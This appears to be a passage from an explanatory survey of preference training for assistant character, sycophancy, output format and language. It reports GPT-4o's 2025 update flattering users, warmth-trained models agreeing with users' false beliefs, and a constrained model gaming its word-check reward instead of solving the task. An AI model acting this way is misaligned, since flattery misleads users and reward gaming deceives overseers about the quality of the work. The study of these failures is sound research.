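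For each character, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous character is about finding thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious subjects. The researchers then wrote several prompts to suit each statement, had a larger Llama model produce many similar ones, and added LIMA, an existing public set of requests.

The first round of training uses preference pairs. The teacher, a stronger model called GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers each prompt in character, and its answer becomes the chosen one. The student (the model in training) answers the same prompt without seeing the constitution, and its ordinary answer becomes the rejected one. Nobody judges the two answers, because the way each was produced determines its label. Lambert similarly made his rejected goldfish poem by leaving out a rule. DPO then trains the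 student on the pairs.

The second round is SFT on text that the student writes about itself, which is meant to fill in details of the character that the ten statements leave out. The researchers sample 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts that ask the student to reflect on its character, for instance by writing a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself. In one answer, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The student also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The training ends with one pass of SFT over these 12,000 transcripts.

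### Which trait would you rather have?

A model's description of its own personality is only weakly related to how people perceive it, so Maiya and colleagues studied their models' choices instead. They told a model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it without saying which it had chosen. The model answered a real user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air guessed the trait from the answer. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, the researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait. Elo scores are Bradley–Terry scores in other units, so a model should choose a trait over one scored 400 points lower ten times out of eleven.

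Before training, the three models favoured different traits. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma more excitable and even anxious. The average correlation between their rankings of the traits was 0.44, where 1 means the same order. Training with the loving constitution raised it to 0.87, making the three personalities largely the same.

This is less surprising because all three models had learned from the same teacher, which was also the judge. Sharing a teacher would have made them more alike even if the teacher had played the part oddly. The researchers acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity, and they suggest repeating the tests with people and other judges.

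Training also suppressed traits opposed to the wanted ones, although the constitutions list only wanted behaviour. For example, the misaligned models became more argumentative and less remorseful. The paper takes this as a sign that a model learns the intent of a constitution as well as its explicit wording. Elo scores are relative, so some traits had to fall when others rose, but it is informative that the opposites fell furthest.

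### Staying in character

Developers can also give a model a character with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, or with activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal numbers as it writes. Maiya and colleagues compared these two methods with training by telling each model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. They then used a small classifier to predict from the answer which of the eleven characters the model had.

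Training gave the best average result across the models. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering kept the character much better on Llama and Gemma but worked poorly on Qwen, and it could make answers absurd. When asked whether vaccines are a way for doctors to make money, a Llama model steered to be sarcastic produced long stretches of capital letters and one enormous hyphenated word. The trained version made a recognisable joke about YouTube comments.

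In a harder test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The test is harder because the bland first answer can lead the trained model to continue in the same voice. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines how often its guesses are right with what share of each character's examples it finds. A perfect score is 1, and guessing at random among eleven characters would give about 0.09. The other rows show how often a judge (GLM 4.5 Air again) found the fully trained model's answers more coherent.

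| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after the DPO round only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after both rounds | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than after the DPO round only | 77% | 75% | 88% |
| More coherent than with a system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than with steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

Gemma's 57% against a system prompt has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is close to a tie. Gemma seems to play a part well without overdoing it.

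The researchers also ran five standard benchmarks on the flourishing, loving and misaligned models. They report that only the misaligned character notably reduced capability, which may be by design because its constitution calls for misleading advice. Their scores mostly support this, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing character and to 47.4 with the loving one. The standard errors are 1.2 points, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Affection isn't an obvious cause either, because the flourishing character is supposed to tell hard truths and lowered the score about as much. Llama and Gemma showed no such drop with the loving character.

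### How much of this is preference training?

Open Character Training ends with SFT, so its final results don't isolate the effect of the preference pairs. The closest evidence is the result after the DPO round alone, when the classifier already recognised the characters far more often than chance, even in the "Tell me more" test. The SFT round then made the characters harder to dislodge.

The coherence scores suggest that the second round may also tone down an exaggerated character. Every preference pair in the first round favours more of the character and none penalises too much of it, so a sarcastic model could become too sarcastic, just as the model trained to use more bold headings came to use too many. Training on its own longer reflections and conversations might make it more natural again, although Maiya and colleagues attribute the improvement to a deeper integration of the traits.

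Even the first round wasn't purely preference training, because the researchers added an SFT term on the teacher's answers, with a weight of 0.1, and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. More importantly, they didn't train a model by SFT on the teacher's answers alone for comparison. That might have worked well too, since those answers are good demonstrations of the character and GPT-4o learned the voices of novelists from demonstrations. The experiment shows that preference pairs can teach a character, but not whether they are necessary.

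An anonymous draft, *Side Effects of Character Training*, gives more detail on timing. It uses EigenBench, in which models judge each other's responses to moral dilemmas against a constitution, and the judgments of higher-scoring models count for more. For Qwen with the loving character, much of the gain appeared early in the DPO round. Some checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) scored at least as high as the one at the end of that round. The best score came at the end of the SFT round. This agrees with the classifier results, but it covers one model and one character.

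Some models also learn a character more easily than others. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to make models cautious with money and other resources. Gemma and Qwen models could all follow the constitution when it was in the prompt, but Gemma learned it much more easily from training. Qwen also had the lowest scores in the "Tell me more" test. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution, though declarative phrasing helped. If a model isn't learning its character, it is probably better to try more training before rewriting the ten statements.

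### Sounding humorous and being funny

Humour looks easy on these measures, but they don't test whether a reader would laugh. Training Qwen on the humorous constitution raised its EigenBench score for humour by 226 points, the second-largest gain among the eleven characters in *Side Effects of Character Training*. Putting the constitution in the prompt also worked very well. The judges assessed whether an answer fitted statements about levity and gentle teasing, and a feeble pun fits them. The joke was the only behaviour in the opening section's table that nobody could easily state, demonstrate or check.

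The largest test of that harder goal uses *The New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest. The magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, readers send in captions, and other readers rate them online. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) collected eight years of these ratings, more than 250 million on over 2.2 million captions. A bandit algorithm used the ratings so far to choose which captions to show next.

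Zhang, Jain and colleagues found that RLHF and DPO had clear limits on this kind of creative task. Even GPT-4 and Claude, among the strongest models at the time, wrote worse captions than the top human contestants. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the comparison with people may be out of date. A shortage of judgements can't explain the difficulty with training. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 choices to make GPT-2's fiction more cheerful.

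One likely reason is that cheerfulness, unlike a joke, carries over from one text to another. A model that learns to write a smiling constable can also write a smiling shopkeeper, but a preference pair that ranks two captions for a cartoon of two dogs in an office teaches it mainly about that cartoon. The best captions share something much more abstract than a cheerful vocabulary, and a model may already have to be fairly good at jokes to learn it.

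Judging captions seems to be easier to learn. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) trained models to rank captions from the same contest, using a small amount of human preference data, and reports that the models reached expert level. In the test, a model or a person reads a description of a cartoon and picks the funnier of two captions, one from the crowd's top ten and one ranked around thousandth.

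A developer could have a model write many captions and use such a judge to pick the best. The ratings cover about 366 contests, with an average of roughly 6,000 captions each, so about 1 entry in 600 reaches the top ten. If a model's captions were as good and as varied as the public's, a batch of 10 would have less than a 2% chance of including a top-ten caption, and a batch of 600 would have a 63% chance. The judge would also have to find that caption. To choose among hundreds of attempts, a developer needs a judge that can tell the fifth-best caption from the fiftieth, which is much harder than telling it from the thousandth.

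### A model that flattered its users

Users can judge a model's manner too, but giving their judgements more weight can make the model more sycophantic, which means that it tells people what they want to hear. This happened noticeably in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

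OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week.

After SFT, OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o by reinforcement learning with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety, agreement with its written guidelines (the Model Spec) and appeal to users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the effect of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

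A reward can lose its influence in this way without changing at all. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. These scores are invented for illustration:

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Users' thumbs | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with weights of 80% and 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total with weights of 60% and 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

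Training favours the frank answer until thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the total reward. Above that share, it favours flattery, even though the primary reward still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin.

A thumbs-up also differs from the preference labels in most experiments because it rates a single answer and comes from the person the answer was for. A hired labeller comparing two replies about somebody else's business plan has no reason to mind the frank one. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who liked a flattering answer about their business plan may feel differently about it a year later.

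Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. The results of automated behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over personality problems even when the only evidence is people's judgement.

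Some people could recognise the sycophancy before anyone had measured it, which is the usual argument for relying on human judgement. But users' judgements had also rewarded the sycophancy. The goal was not hard to state, since the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The outcome depended on whose judgements were counted and how much weight they were given.

It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each of several changes may have played a part, including changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It doesn't report training a version without the ratings to see whether the flattery stopped.

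### Warmth taught by example

Teaching tone through demonstrations instead of users' ratings does not necessarily avoid the problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used only SFT and got a similar result. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the model's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts, and they checked a sample of 50. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

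The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on resisting conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The increase was larger when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief along with the question. For example, when a user who is feeling down thinks the Earth is flat, the original model's reply corrects the belief, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees with it.

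| What the user's message added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These are averages from several statistical models, so small differences between the rows don't mean much. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract are larger than the average for plain questions on any of the four tests. The higher figures presumably come from particular models and conditions.

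Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to what the training is meant to teach, and Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule this out. The warm models did about as well as before on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but allowing for length barely changed the result. The strongest evidence came from training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These cold models did about as well as the original models or better. The researchers note that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth, but it is hard to see what else would explain such a consistent gap.

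The demonstrations were supposed to contain the same facts as the original replies, but the models seem to have learned agreeableness from them, perhaps because comfort and agreement go together in what people write. Someone who comforts a friend often avoids contradicting them. A model that becomes more likely to use comforting language may therefore also become more likely to agree.

This shows that a model can become sycophantic without further preference training. It doesn't rule out a role for earlier preference training, because all five models were finished assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in that earlier training, in which case the warm demonstrations would have amplified a habit the models already had. Running the same experiment on models that had only been through SFT would help to show whether the demonstrations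 create the sycophancy or amplify it.

Other characters also have side effects. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, Qwen trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on the misaligned constitution, more than the 115 gained by Qwen trained to be misaligned. A sarcastic system prompt had no such effect, apparently because the judges treated prompted sarcasm as a performance. Training on any character except a "good" one, including the loving character, also lowered the model's score for goodness. According to the draft, model judges may be unreliable about misalignment. All the scenarios are also moral dilemmas, in which sarcasm is bound to look bad.

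Fine-tuning itself may cause part of the damage. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes SFT runs for 24 traits on three models and measures how training for one trait shifts the others. Some of the shifts were similar whichever trait was trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, these shared shifts were back towards the model as it was before assistant training, with a correlation of 0.88 across the traits. Almost any new training may therefore undo some of the character that earlier training built. This can't be the main cause of the warm models' errors, because the cold models had just as much new training.

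Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or using demonstrations of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. Preference pairs could also teach a model to be both warm and accurate. For the sad user who thinks the Earth is flat, a developer could mark a kind reply that corrects the mistake as preferred over an equally kind one that agrees with it. Since both replies are warm, warmth would largely cancel in the DPO loss, and the label would reflect the correction. The two replies would be very similar, though, so the developer would have to watch for a problem Razin and colleagues found, in which training makes the preferred reply less likely as well as the rejected one.

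## Output formats: layout, length and written constraints

Developers can check an answer's format more easily than its warmth, but most requests about format combine something a program can check with something only a reader can judge. For example, a program can check whether an answer has fewer than 200 words, but a reader has to judge whether 200 words were enough to explain the subject. The table starts with the requests that are easiest to check.

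| Request | What a program can check | What a reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in valid JSON with these fields | The syntax and the field names | Whether the values are right |
| Use fewer than 200 words | The word count | Whether anything important is missing |
| Start each sentence with g | The first letters | Whether the poem is any good |
| Back the claim with an exact quotation | Whether the words appear in the source | Whether they support the claim |
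| Use a list if it helps | Whether there is a list | Whether it helps |
| Make it long enough | The length | Whether it is long enough |

When the middle column covers most of what the user wants, developers can use the program's result directly as a reward, as they also do for the language of an answer. When the right-hand column matters more, they need somebody's judgement, usually given as comparisons. *STAIF* (2026) describes a method that divides constraints this way, using preference training for soft ones and checkable rewards for hard ones.

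### Rewards from a program

To train with a rule-based reward, a developer has the model write several answers to each prompt and runs the check on each one. A common algorithm, GRPO, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If 4 out of 16 answers keep to the word limit, those 4 become more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO still compares answers, but nobody has to label them or train a reward model.

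This saving is one reason why rule-based rewards have taken over much of the training on checkable constraints. Another is that a word count is as accurate on the model's latest answers as on its earliest ones, whereas a reward model becomes less reliable as the answers change. Developers can also produce suitable prompts in bulk. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses 56,339 of them, with constraints from the 25 types in IFEval, the test that the goldfish prompt imitates. *VISA* (2026), a method for producing training data about images, reuses its data checks to reward each answer according to the share of constraints it meets.

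Training can reward a correct format only if the model sometimes produces one. *VerIF* (2025) tested this by giving small models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt and counting the prompt as solved if any attempt was correct. Their success rate was over 20% higher than with one attempt, so the models could already write many of the answers that training would need to reinforce.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, directly compared rule-based rewards with DPO. They added up to five constraints to ordinary requests and collected answers from five models. For 31,751 prompts, they used short programs to pair an answer that met every constraint with one that missed at least one. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model either on those pairs with DPO or on the same prompts with GRPO. They tested it on IFEval, whose types of constraint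 were in the training data, and on IFBench, their own test of 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question.

| Starting model and training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT: DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| After SFT: GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and DPO: more DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| After SFT and DPO: GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

Rule-based rewards did better in every case, by 9 or 10 points on familiar constraints but only 1 to 3 on new ones. DPO learned from a fixed set of answers, mostly from other models, while GRPO learned from answers that Tülu had just written. Running DPO on Tülu's own answers, sorted by the same programs, would show how much of the gap comes from the source of the answers.

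Models followed new constraints better when they were trained on a wider range of constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further types of constraint for training and combined several in each prompt. Training the DPO version of Tülu on these prompts raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Using five or six constraints per training prompt worked well even though the test prompts never have more than three.

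The reward covers only what the program checks, and a model can exploit this. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The answer also had to be at least 972 words long, highlight six passages, use "interview" five times and include four other words, such as "shoulder". The trained model repeatedly wrote the five required words in bold instead of working out the price. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

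Pyatkin and colleagues reduced the problem by bringing back a reward model. An answer that passed the program's check gained an extra point if the reward model scored it above a fixed threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. With a single constraint worth one point, a good answer that follows it scores 2, a poor answer that follows it scores 0.5 and an answer that breaks it scores 0. This brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6, with IFEval at 86.1 and IFBench at 30. The researchers call the loss in instruction following slight, which is fair for IFEval, but on IFBench the gain over the starting model shrank from 19 points to under 5. They report these scores after 1,100 steps, so longer training might have recovered some of that gain.

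### Building pairs for a constraint

Preference pairs are still useful for teaching checkable constraints, even though rule-based rewards are also available. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO, which trains on such pairs, took less computing power than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and performed better, especially on tests such as IFEval.

Lambert's recipe for the goldfish poem works for many constraints. The developer samples answers with and without the rule in the prompt, but stores only the prompt that includes it. Checking both answers against the rule is worthwhile, because an answer to the unconstrained prompt can follow it by accident. This is unlikely when sentences must start with g, but quite likely when the rule is a 200-word limit on a simple question.

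Lambert's rejected poem was also the weaker one, so training on the pair favours better verse as well as words starting with g. One would usually expect the freely written poem to be better, because a poet who can use any word has more good lines to choose from. When Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate answers while ignoring the constraints, it scored the model lower after constraint training than before. If the rejected poem were the better one, training on the pair would teach the model to write worse verse along with more words starting with g.

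A developer could avoid this by using the same two poems in two preference pairs. The g poem is chosen when the prompt contains the rule, and the other poem is chosen when the prompt forbids starting every sentence with g. Each poem is chosen once, so differences in quality should roughly cancel, and the model should mainly learn the link between the rule and the letter.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO), which builds pairs in much this way but for a different problem, that of requests with several constraints. Suppose the goldfish poem must also have fewer than 40 words and not mention a bowl. One poem starts every sentence with g and is short enough, but mentions a bowl. Another breaks both of those rules but leaves out the bowl. A developer who counts rules would label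 the first poem as chosen, because it follows two and the second follows only one. DPO would then also train the model to favour mentioning a bowl, against the user's request.

RPO changes the prompt instead of looking for a better poem. It replaces each rule that the chosen poem broke with its opposite, so the prompt now asks the model to mention a bowl. The chosen poem now follows all three rules and the other poem follows none. RPO also makes a second pair from the same poems by reversing the two rules that the other poem broke, so that poem becomes the chosen one.

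The loss is close to DPO's:

$$L_{\text{RPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \gamma g).$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the DPO implicit rewards, calculated with the rewritten prompt, $g$ is the number of rules on which the two answers differ (three for the poems), and $\gamma$ is 0.05. Subtracting $\gamma g$ makes training push for a wider gap when the answers differ on more rules.

Rewriting the constraints greatly reduces the sampling needed, because answers rarely meet every constraint when there are many. Huang and colleagues sampled five answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 5,000 prompts. With fewer than five constraints, they could build a pair whose chosen answer met them all 59% of the time. With five or more, they could do so 23% of the time, or 28% when a stronger model revised the best answer. After rewriting, every chosen answer meets all the constraints, provided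 that the check and the rewritten constraint are correct.

They tested the method on SysBench, which measures whether a model follows its system prompt over five turns, and on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three turns.

| Training | SysBench, 8B model | Multi-IF, 8B model | SysBench, 70B model | Multi-IF, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 75.6 |
| SFT | 56.4 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
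| DPO | 62.5 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 75.9 |
| RPO | 67.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 | 78.2 |

RPO had 20,000 pairs in this comparison and DPO had 5,000, but the quantity of data explains little of the difference in results. When both had 5,000 pairs, the smaller model followed every constraint in 70.9% of SysBench requests after RPO and 66.7% after DPO. With 20,000 pairs each, the figures were 71.3% and 66.8%.

RPO depends on a language model to check each constraint and write its opposite. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes gets the opposite wrong and that some constraints can't be reversed. Other constraints have opposites that a developer wouldn't want to train a model to follow. For example, reversing "don't insult the customer" would produce a prompt that asks for insults and a chosen answer that contains them.

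### Exact quotations that also support the claim

A quotation offered as evidence has to be exact and relevant, and GopherCite, an early system, used a different method for each requirement. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built it at DeepMind from a 280-billion-parameter model (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). GopherCite answered questions with a claim, the title of a web page and a quotation from that page.

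Software could guarantee that the quotation was exact. The model wrote its answers in a fixed syntax, and when it reached the quotation, the software allowed only words that continued a passage in the source. But the restriction did not make the passage relevant. When the researchers gave the original model a few examples and applied the restriction, people judged only 21% of its answers to explanatory questions both plausible and supported by the quotation.

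To improve relevance, the researchers asked contractors to mark whether each answer was plausible and supported, and to say which of two answers they preferred. Contractors also selected about 5,000 of the model's own answers, which served as demonstrations of the syntax. The researchers trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons and used it both for RLHF and to pick the best of several answers. The table shows how often people found the resulting answers plausible and supported.

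| Method | Short factual questions | Explanatory questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| RLHF, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| SFT, best of 64 answers | 80% | 58% |
| RLHF, best of 64 or 16 answers | 75% | 67% |

Each figure comes from roughly 120 questions and has a margin of 6 to 8 points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain, but the gain from choosing among answers is much clearer. The reward model's score also helped decide when to reply "I don't know". When the system declined about 30% of the questions, its best results rose to over 90% on factual questions and over 80% on explanatory ones.

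GopherCite did no better than before on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. A quotation can support a false claim, and some of the supporting pages describe fictional worlds. Menick and colleagues also found that when raters compared GopherCite's answers with human ones, their preferences often depended on an answer's structure rather than its content.

### One question answered in prose and in lists

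*Beyond “Just Style”* shows how far preference training can change the layout of an answer. Lambert asked two versions of Tülu 3 70B, one before DPO and one after, what reinforcement learning from human feedback is.

Before DPO, the model wrote four connected paragraphs covering the definition, the idea behind the method, its benefits and its difficulties. After DPO, it wrote two paragraphs and a numbered list of five points with bold titles. It then listed four applications and four challenges under separate headings, and finished with a closing paragraph. The new answer was nearly twice as long, although Lambert notes that the information was similar.

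Whether the lists help is debatable. The five numbered points look like steps, but they mix parts of the process, such as a feedback loop, with alternative techniques. One point does explain the method's central idea, that a system can compare pairs of actions and work out a reward from people's choices. The earlier answer only mentions "preferences between actions" among several types of feedback. A reader in a hurry might find the idea faster in the list, though nothing marks it as more important than the other four points.

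Lambert also defends style on the grounds that people keep finding value in it, since retelling a familiar story can produce a best-selling book. He says answers grow because many users prefer a long, complete answer to a terse one, and because a longer answer can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone who judges it quickly. When Starling Beta, an open model from 2024, went through RLHF, its answers got longer and it rose ten places on Arena.

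But he thinks many teams went too far in pursuit of scores from automatic judges, and that their models gained little in real use. He quotes the developers of an early Qwen model, who found that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. The team behind Olmo 3 preferred a version of its model that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning to the versions with the highest chat scores.

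### How a taste for bold type gets into a model

Longer answers tend to win. In one set of votes from Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. In GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. But longer answers may also be better, and so may answers with lists.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, separated layout from content by collecting answers with a particular feature and removing only that feature. They made 200 pairs for each feature and used GPT-4 Turbo and several reward models to choose the better answer in each pair. The table shows how often the answer with the feature won, counting ties as half a win.

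| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX reward model | ArmoRM reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 89.5% | 95.5% | 98% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 68.5% | 50.5% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 15% | 55% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Links | 87.3% | 64.5% | 27% |

All three favoured bold type but differed on nearly everything else, so a model trained against one could end up with a different layout from a model trained against another.

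Zhang and colleagues expect an unbiased judge to choose each version in a matched pair about half the time. This seems too strict, since bold type can help a reader find the main point, and a judge may be right to prefer it. The cases where bold type led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content are stronger evidence of harm. The evidence about people is weaker because it comes from existing votes, and the researchers didn't ask people to judge the matched pairs. They conclude from those votes that people share GPT-4's preference for length, bold type, lists and exclamation marks, usually less strongly, but not its preference for emojis and links.

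A small amount of data can bias a reward model towards a format. Researchers removed every answer with bold type from a training set, then added pairs in which the answer with bold type was labelled as better. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data (at most about 500 pairs), the reward model chose bold type in 88% of tests, up from 57.5%. The same share of pairs favouring lists raised the win rate of lists from 51% to 77.5%. Removing the original answers with bold type probably made this easier, because it left no examples of bold type being unhelpful.

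Preference training can then turn a mild taste into a fixed habit. Suppose people choose the answer with bold type 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal, and the model uses bold type in 10% of its answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, bold type adds $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, to an answer's reward. Since RLHF's best model scales each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, setting $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of using bold type by

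$$e^{\log(0.6/0.4)/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58.$$

Odds of 1 to 9 become about 6.4 to 1, so the model would use bold type in 87% of its answers. Real training may stop well before this point, but it also makes bold type more common.

Zhang and colleagues observed this amplification in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used a lot of bold type and lists. DPO increased both with all four reward models they tried, including one trained on data that contained neither. In another experiment, they started from a version of Llama that used less of this formatting and collected new answers in rounds. One round on 20,000 prompts changed layout about as much as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and further rounds increased the effect. Their explanation is that a model can change its layout much more easily than it can improve its content.

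### Correcting for length and layout

One remedy is to delete every pair in which either answer uses lists or bold type. Doing so removed 57% of the training set, and the resulting reward model was less accurate, even on test pairs where layout couldn't have influenced the label.

Zhang and colleagues kept the data and trained a reward model with two scores, $r_A$ for quality and $r_D$ for layout. Their sum has to predict the human choice:

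$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_A(x, y_w) + r_D(x, y_w) - r_A(x, y_l) - r_D(x, y_l)\big).$$

Another loss term penalises any correlation between the quality score $r_A$ and the number of bold words or list items, and rewards the same correlation for the layout score $r_D$. The layout score therefore captures the judges' preference for bold type and lists, and a developer can train an assistant on the quality score alone. This reduced the win rate of bold type from 89% to 50.5% and that of lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy elsewhere. The method needs a feature that a program can count, so it can remove a general preference for lists but can't identify which lists were useful.

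Lambert notes that the AlpacaEval and WildBench benchmarks include a similar correction for length, so that short, useful answers can win. The correction estimates how much extra length helps an answer and subtracts that advantage. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, so the logarithm of its odds of winning is 0.41, and its answers are 200 words longer than its rival's. If every 100 extra words adds 0.2 to that logarithm, length accounts for 0.4 of the 0.41, and the corrected win rate is about 50%. If some answers were longer because the question needed it, the correction removes credit they deserved.

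Length-controlled DPO changes the training instead of the test. DPO's implicit reward adds up a contribution from every token. If training raises the log probability of each token by 0.01, an answer of 400 tokens gains four times as much as one of 100. One version of the loss removes this advantage by dividing by the number of tokens in the answer, $|y|$:

$$\hat r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

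This doesn't guarantee short answers. Lambert's longer Tülu answer came from a model trained with length-controlled DPO. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes developers using a length-normalised loss to stop a 27-billion-parameter model from repeating itself. They paired a clean answer with a repetitive one for each of 4,460 prompts. The share of bad answers fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but the average answer grew from 1,198 tokens to 3,681, and accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. Fine-tuning the model on its own clean answers before DPO repaired the damage. Dividing by length corrects how the loss is calculated, but training on repetition can still change answer length in other ways.

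Developers can also train a model to follow the user's instructions on length and layout. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, annotators wrote system prompts that set requirements such as length, format and tone, then talked with the models and judged how consistently they followed those instructions. Preference pairs collected this way can favour a short answer under one system prompt and a long one under another.

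### Markers the reader never sees

A chat model's text includes special formatting tokens, meant only for the software, that mark where each message comes from, where it is going and when it ends. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when these tokens counted towards the DPO loss, models could repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

The developers hypothesised that the faults arose because the same tokens appeared in both answers, so DPO was pushing their probability up and down at once. The word "La" in the library example has a similar conflict, but there the two changes cancel because the text before it is the same in both answers. An end marker follows two different answers, so the changes don't have to cancel. Raising the marker's probability after the chosen answer makes the model more likely to stop, and lowering it after the rejected one makes the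 model more likely to carry on, which would fit both faults.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" leaves special tokens out of the DPO loss for both the chosen and rejected answers. It also adds an SFT term on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, which helps preserve the format and stop the chosen answer from becoming less likely. Early training data had too many emojis and exclamation marks, so the Llama team wrote rules to remove or edit the affected examples.

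## Answering in the right language, and answering fluently

A program can check the language of an answer almost as easily as its length, and a developer can state the language rule in one line, but models still break it. Answering wholly or partly in a language the user didn't ask for is called language confusion. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which Llama 3.1 8B answers a Korean prompt in Korean with some Ukrainian words mixed in. Three studies have tested preference training against language confusion, and their results differ on how well it works. A model can also keep to Korean but write it clumsily, which is much harder to detect.

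### Three ways to count

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. Some prompts are written in the language the user wants the answer in. The rest are cross-lingual, with English instructions to answer in another language.

Their line pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language, according to a language-detection program. Among the answers that pass this test, their word pass rate is the share with no stray word. For Korean, Russian and four other languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, the word test looks for English dictionary words. For Spanish and other languages that do, it can only look for characters from another alphabet, so "La library cierra a las seis" would pass.

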